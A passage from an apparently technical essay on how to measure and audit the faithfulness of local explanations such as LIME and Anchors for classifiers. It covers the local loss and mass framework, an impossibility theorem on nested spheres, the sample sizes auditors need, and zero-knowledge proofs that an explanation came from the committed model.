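With a hundred features, a surrogate that reverses the direction of one feature's effect still has an R² that most people would call excellent. Its label agreement is close to the 94.5 per cent of the tangent that missed one arm of the V-shaped boundary. More samples would not help, since these are the true averages. If the reversed feature is one the applicant can change, such as the size of the loan, the explanation could lead her to change it in the wrong direction. Least squares would not make this error on a linear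 f, but it can on a network whose slope along that feature at x is opposite to its slope over most of the neighbourhood.

This limits how well scores can be compared between methods. Tan and colleagues report a higher R² for each version of GLIME than for LIME, but each version draws its own kind of samples, so each R² is computed on different points, across which f varies by a different amount. The same applies to the grids of Sevillano-García and colleagues and to the comparisons in *ABLE*. To learn which surrogate is better, one has to score both on the same points, which should come from the region where the explanation will be used.

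### Samples unlike real data

These scores are computed on artificial inputs, many of which are implausible because LIME samples each feature independently. Suppose income and loan size have a correlation of 0.95 and the software draws each from its own normal distribution. About half the samples then have a combination of income and loan size more unusual than those of 99 per cent of real applicants. With ten such pairs of features, fewer than one sample in a thousand has no combination this unusual.

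The same problem is easier to see with images, where LIME fills the missing superpixels with flat colour and the REVEL experiments covered patches with grey squares. A model may behave differently on inputs unlike real data, so a score that averages over them may be higher or lower than the explanation's agreement with the model on inputs that people will actually submit. This does not affect the fit when f is linear, because the same weights apply to realistic and unrealistic inputs.

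Correlation could make the task easier. If a hundred features mostly repeat five underlying ones, real applicants differ in only about five directions, and a few thousand samples drawn along those directions would cover them well. Sampling each feature independently loses this advantage. Tan and colleagues mention that their framework can build feature correlations into the sampling distribution, but someone must first estimate those correlations from the data, because black-box access to f does not provide them.

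### Sampling error and rejection

A fidelity score is only an average, but it can be precise. If g agrees with f's label on 95 per cent of 5,000 fresh, equally weighted samples, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 0.6 percentage points either way. This margin is the same for ten features as for a thousand. It applies to agreement on the distribution the samples came from, so anyone who reports it should name that distribution.

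The samples have to be fresh because a linear function with many weights can fit noise. On the samples used for the fit, least squares with k features and m samples gives an average R² of k/(m − 1) even if the outputs are purely random. For the default 1,000 samples and the 84 superpixels of an example image in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, this is 0.08, small enough to ignore. Sevillano-García and colleagues used as few as 100 samples per explanation. With 100 samples and a grid of 64 patches, pure noise would give an R² of about 0.65.

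If f and g agree on all 5,000 fresh samples, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on at most 0.06 per cent of the distribution. In the hundred-feature network above, the cone containing all of its errors holds less than a ten-thousandth of that 0.06 per cent, so 5,000 samples would be very unlikely to reveal any of them.

Rejecting a surrogate is much easier. Suppose the bank requires 90 per cent label agreement and a surrogate reaches 80 per cent on 100 fresh samples. The interval runs from about 72 to 88 per cent, so the bank can discard the surrogate after a fiftieth of LIME's usual number of queries. A low score is stronger evidence against a method when the test favours that method. Amparore and colleagues scored LIME on the kind of neighbourhood it uses itself, and its F1 on the drug-data network was still very low. That is good reason not to use those explanations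 even close to the input.

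## How small the region must be, and who can check it

A bank can raise the fidelity of almost any explanation by shrinking the region in which the explanation has to hold. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore make the region part of the explanation. They define a local explanation of x as a pair (R_x, g_x), where R_x is a region containing x and g_x is a simple classifier meant to imitate f inside it. They then describe the pair with two numbers:

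$$\text{local loss}=P\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr],\qquad \text{local mass}=P\bigl[x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

Here x′ is a new applicant from the population. The local loss is the share of applicants in the region whom g misclassifies, and the local mass is the share of all applicants who fall in the region.

If the region contains only x, the loss is zero, but the explanation merely repeats the decision, which makes it trivial in Günther and colleagues' sense. At the other extreme, a region covering everyone requires g to replace f completely. For the network x₂ − |x₁| and its tangent at (2, 3), suppose the applicants are spread evenly over the largest of the squares used earlier:

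| Region around (2, 3) | Local mass | Local loss, network | Local loss, linear model x₂ − x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Square of half-width 2 | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Square of half-width 4 | 16% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Square of half-width 10 | 100% | 15.9% | 0% |

"100 per cent fidelity" would be true of the first two rows for the network and of every row for the linear model, so the figure means little unless the report also states the region.

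LIME and gradient methods normally don't specify the region where their explanations apply. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that a gradient implicitly describes f on some small ball around x, and that LIME is similar. They exclude SHAP because it is unclear which region or local classifier its values would correspond to.

To judge an explainer as a whole, they set a threshold γ and count the share of applicants whose local loss is at least γ. An average would not show how the errors are distributed. An average loss of 5 per cent could mean that every explanation is wrong for 5 per cent of its region, or that only one in ten is wrong, but for half of its region.

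### Three nested spheres

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a classifier for which no linear explanation on a ball can have both a low loss and a large mass. The data lie on three concentric spheres, with a third of the data on each. The classifier approves the inner and outer spheres and declines the middle one. With d features, the radii are 1 − α, 1 and 1 + β, where α = 1/(3,670,016 d⁴) and β = 1/(3,584 d²).

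Take any point on the outer sphere, any ball containing it, and any linear classifier on that ball. For five or more features, the theorem gives

$$\text{local loss}\ge\tfrac16\qquad\text{or}\qquad\text{local mass}\le 3^{\,1-d}.$$

With ten features, an explanation that errs on less than a sixth of its region therefore covers at most one data point in 19,683. With a hundred features, the limit is 5.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸, so in practice the region contains no data point other than the one being explained. If f is linear, however, the explanation can use f itself as g and the whole input space as the region, which gives a loss of 0 and a mass of 1 for any number of features.

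The proof pairs each point on the middle sphere with the point directly above it on the outer sphere. The two have opposite labels, so a linear classifier gets both right only if its flat boundary passes through the tiny gap between them. On a cap of the sphere that extends at least 45 degrees from its centre, the boundary can do this for at most a third of the pairs. Each remaining pair contains at least one error, so at least a third of the points are wrong. The same argument works for the inner and middle spheres. In any large enough ball, matching caps on one of these two pairs of spheres contain at least half of the data, so the loss is at least one sixth.

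One step in the preprint's proof does not support the figure 3^(1−d), however. It treats 3^(1−d) as an upper limit on the share of a sphere that lies within 60 degrees of a point, but the lemma it relies on makes this a lower limit. With three features, for example, the share is 25 per cent, while 3^(−2) is only 11 per cent. The rest of the argument seems to work if the true share replaces 3^(1−d):

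| Features | Largest local mass as stated | Largest local mass that the argument supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.9% |
| 100 | 5.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

The stated limit may still be true for some other reason. Either way, the region shrinks exponentially with the number of features, but if the weaker reading is correct, a ten-feature explanation could cover a useful share of the population.

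The classifier is also an extreme case. With ten features, β is about 3 millionths. If the radius represented an income of $50,000, the bank would approve one applicant and decline another who earned 14 cents less. A ReLU network can represent such a rule, but nobody has shown that training produces anything like it. For real explainers, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue the point without measuring it. They would hardly expect the linear classifier implied by a SmoothGrad pixel map to work on other natural images, because the map is so specific to one image. This is plausible and consistent with the tiny exact polytopes found in digit networks, but a region of approximate agreement can be much larger than a polytope.

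Balls work poorly as regions when there are many features, because they limit every feature at once. For example, an applicant might have x₁ = 1 and 98 further standardised features that the network x₂ − |x₁| ignores. The largest ball around her that stays on her side of the bend has a radius of 1 and covers less than 10⁻⁷⁹ of a normally distributed population. The region where x₁ is positive covers half of the population, and her tangent is exact there too. Even the three spheres have a large region with a perfect explanation, since f approves everything beyond a radius of 1 + β/2, which is a third of the data. The theorem therefore limits linear explanations on balls, but it may not limit an explainer that can choose a better shape.

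### What an outsider can verify

The same paper covers how much data an auditor needs if she cannot query f. She might be a regulator, or represent applicants who have pooled their letters from the bank. She receives the decision and the explanation, including its region, for each of n randomly drawn applicants, and has to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least γ.

Let λ be the explainer's locality, the smallest local mass of any of its explanations. Let ε₁ be the auditor's relative tolerance on the threshold γ, ε₂ her tolerance on the estimated share, and ε the larger of the two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any method of auditing, there are a classifier and an explainer on which the method fails with a probability of at least one third if

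$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}},$$

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. They also give a method that succeeds with about

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^{2}}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^{2}\varepsilon_1^{2}}$$

applicants, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both bounds grow roughly like 1/λ.

The successful method is simple. The auditor sets some applicants aside and uses the others to test their explanations, skipping any explanation whose region contains too few people. On average, one applicant in 1/λ falls in a region of mass λ. With 100 applicants in a region, she can estimate a local loss of 10 per cent to within about 6 percentage points, but finding them takes a sample of this size:

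| Local mass | Applicants needed for 100 in the region |
|---|---|
| 100% (a linear model) | 100 |
| 4% | 2,500 |
| 0.005% | 2 million |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 billion |
| 5.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 2 × 10⁴⁹ |

For a linear model, the bank can give everyone the same g and declare the whole population as its region. If the auditor then checks 300 applicants and finds no disagreement, he or she can be 95 per cent confident that the loss is at most about 1 per cent, however many features there are.

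In the worst case, she cannot make do with a smaller sample by combining weak evidence from many regions. A simplified version of the lower bound's proof shows why. Suppose two banks explain every decision with "we approve everyone in this region". At the first bank, the explanation is wrong for 5 per cent of applicants in half of the regions and for 15 per cent in the other half. At the second, it is wrong for 10 per cent in every region. With γ at 12 per cent, half of the first bank's explanations fail and none of the second bank's do. But an auditor who never sees more than one applicant per region finds 10 per cent errors at both banks.

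The auditor could begin to see the difference from two applicants in the same region, because the first bank's errors cluster. To prevent this, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg use longer lists of error rates that have the same average, the same average square and the same averages for a series of higher powers. The auditor then cannot distinguish the lists until some region contains on the order of 1/ε applicants. The explainer in this proof makes up its explanations without using f.

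The lower bound is a weaker limit on auditing any particular bank, because the classifier and explainer in the proof are chosen after the auditor's method is fixed. Its constants are also small. With ε = 0.01 and λ at one in a million, the proof guarantees failure only for audits of up to about 13,000 applicants. The upper bound can also be too pessimistic, because λ is the smallest mass of any applicant's region. One unusual applicant with a tiny region makes the bound useless, even if the auditor can easily check everyone else's explanation.

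*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) studies a related learning problem whose results apply to constant explanations, such as anchors. The problem's difficulty depends on how many points one can choose so that none lies in another's region. Tiny regions allow very many such points, which supports the negative result. Even a successful audit would establish only that g matches f in the stated regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg acknowledge that an explanation can pass and still mislead in some other way.

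### Auditors with access to the model

An auditor who can query f can generate points inside the region instead of waiting for applicants to fall in it. With 100 queries, she gets the same 6-point margin whatever the local mass is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that a third party with more access to the model is the only way forward, but leave open what kind of access it would need.

To measure local loss, an auditor needs real records from the region or a good model of the population, as well as the ability to query the classifier. Local loss concerns real applicants, and testing artificial points can give a very different result. In the three-spheres example with ten features, an auditor might test the explanation "approve everyone" in a ball of radius 1 around a point on the outer sphere. The classifier declines only inputs in a shell about 1.4 millionths thick, so if the auditor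 drew 5,000 points uniformly at random from the ball, the classifier would very probably approve them all. But about a third of the real data in the ball lies on the middle sphere, where the explanation is wrong.

Artificial points may be the right test for someone planning a change. If an applicant wants to know how a higher income would affect the decision with everything else fixed, the region she cares about is a line. The line has zero local mass, so other people's decisions cannot verify the explanation there, but direct queries to the model along the line can. A small local mass therefore makes an explanation hard for outsiders to check, but the explanation can still be useful to her.

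Large audits can require a lot of computation even when the auditor has access to the model. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which the model's owner runs the many evaluations behind a statistical claim and the auditor repeats only a few of them. Its definition of a claim would cover "f and g agree on 95 per cent of the inputs from this generator", although the paper is not about explanations. For a ReLU network, an auditor with the weights can also compute the polytope on which the explanation is exact, without sampling.

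### Explanations that state their region

The bank can make checking easier by reporting a region. Anchors reports regions as rules, like the earlier one about income and debt ratio. A rule's coverage is its local mass, and its precision is 1 minus its local loss. Because a rule limits only the features it mentions, its coverage needn't shrink as the data gain features. If half the population meets each condition and the conditions are independent, a rule with two conditions covers a quarter of the population, but one with twenty covers about one person in a million.

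It is therefore easy to make a rule precise by letting it cover few inputs. Koriche and colleagues point out that a rule containing all of the applicant's features always has a precision of 1, and that Anchors doesn't guarantee how long its rule will be. Anchors also only estimates precision from samples. For images, it creates these samples by overlaying parts of the picture on other images, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that the results are completely unrealistic. The share of natural images in the region is then tiny, regardless of the coverage Anchors reports on its own samples.

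For linear explanations, the earlier distinction between relevance error and fidelity error does similar work. The relevance error R concerns only the set A of inputs with the same weighted sum as x, whereas the fidelity error F covers all the samples. For an explanation that matches f at x, Koriche and colleagues split F into two parts:

$$F=P(A)\,R+P(\text{not }A)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{error}\mid\text{not }A].$$

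Dropping the last term gives R ≤ F/P(A). Every profile that matches the applicant on the k features with nonzero weights belongs to A, so P(A) is at least (1 + e^(−κ))^(−k). Combining these two inequalities gives the earlier bound on the relevance error. For five such features, the lower bound on P(A) is 3 per cent when all profiles count equally (κ = 0) and 78 per cent at κ = 3, regardless of how many other features there are. But P(A) is the mass of A among the samples, which vary each yes-or-no feature independently, so the share of real applicants in A may be quite different.

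The guarantee works in only one direction, since an explanation with a high fidelity error can still have a low relevance error. Suppose A contains 1/32 of the samples, and the explanation has no error in A and an average error of 0.5 elsewhere. Its fidelity error is then about 0.48, but its relevance error is zero. Rejecting it for poor fidelity would discard an explanation that holds throughout A.

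Explainers can also rank differently on the two errors. Koriche and colleagues explained neural networks on 16 datasets, with ten inputs from each. On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, LIME had a slightly lower fidelity error than their exact method (0.094 against 0.104). But LIME's surrogates do not reproduce the network's output at x, and in 7 of the 80 classification tasks they missed it by more than 1.0, which is half the distance between the two classes. Both of the methods Koriche and colleagues proposed had consistently lower relevance error than LIME. They designed those methods with relevance in mind, so the result is stronger evidence against relying on fidelity alone than it is for preferring their methods to LIME.

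Because the software can query f, the number of samples it needs grows only slowly with the number of features. For five-feature explanations of inputs with 100 features, Koriche and colleagues prove that about 2.9 million queries are enough to estimate the fidelity error to within 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 features, the same formula gives 4.1 million. They expect far fewer queries to be enough in practice.

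Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is much harder. For ReLU networks, even deciding whether a k-feature explanation can reach a given relevance error is provably NP^PP-hard. Problems in NP^PP combine a search over candidates with a count over exponentially many inputs for each candidate. For a linear f, there is an efficient approximation for a relaxed version of the problem, in which the explanation is a set of features without weights. The hardness result concerns exact answers for the worst networks, and doesn't rule out estimating the relevance error of one given explanation by sampling from its region.

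### Proving that the explanation came from the model

A bank that keeps its model secret could still compute explanations from a different model that looks better, or rerun LIME until the explanation looks harmless. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) uses cryptography to prevent this. The bank first publishes a commitment to its network's weights, a string that reveals nothing about them but prevents the bank from switching to other weights later. With each explanation, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the applicant that the bank ran the declared version of LIME on the committed network without showing her the weights.

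The protocol also stops the bank from choosing convenient samples. The bank commits to one random number, the applicant sends another, and the two numbers together determine the perturbed inputs. The proof covers the network's output on each of these inputs and the regression fitted to them.

Yadav and colleagues tested networks with two layers of 16 units, using 300 samples per explanation. They report that a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check, and was about 13 kilobytes long. A version of LIME that first searches for the nearest decision boundary took nearly 5 minutes. These networks are very small, and rounding their weights for the cryptographic software lowered their accuracy by about 1 per cent.

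Such a proof spares the applicant from collecting other people's explanations, but it establishes only how her own was produced. If LIME is fitted correctly to the small square around (2, 3), the proof will be valid, but the weights will still mislead her at x₁ = −4. Yadav and colleagues list faithfulness as a separate requirement and warn that a bank could train the network itself to produce innocent-looking explanations of biased decisions.

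The same method already verifies f's outputs on samples that the bank didn't choose, so in principle the bank could also declare a region, draw fresh points from it and prove how often g agrees with f on them. The applicant would then have a checked fidelity figure and the region it applies to. This is close to the guaranteed region that makes a gradient informative in Günther and colleagues' Proposition 9, though weaker in one respect, because samples can miss rare errors.
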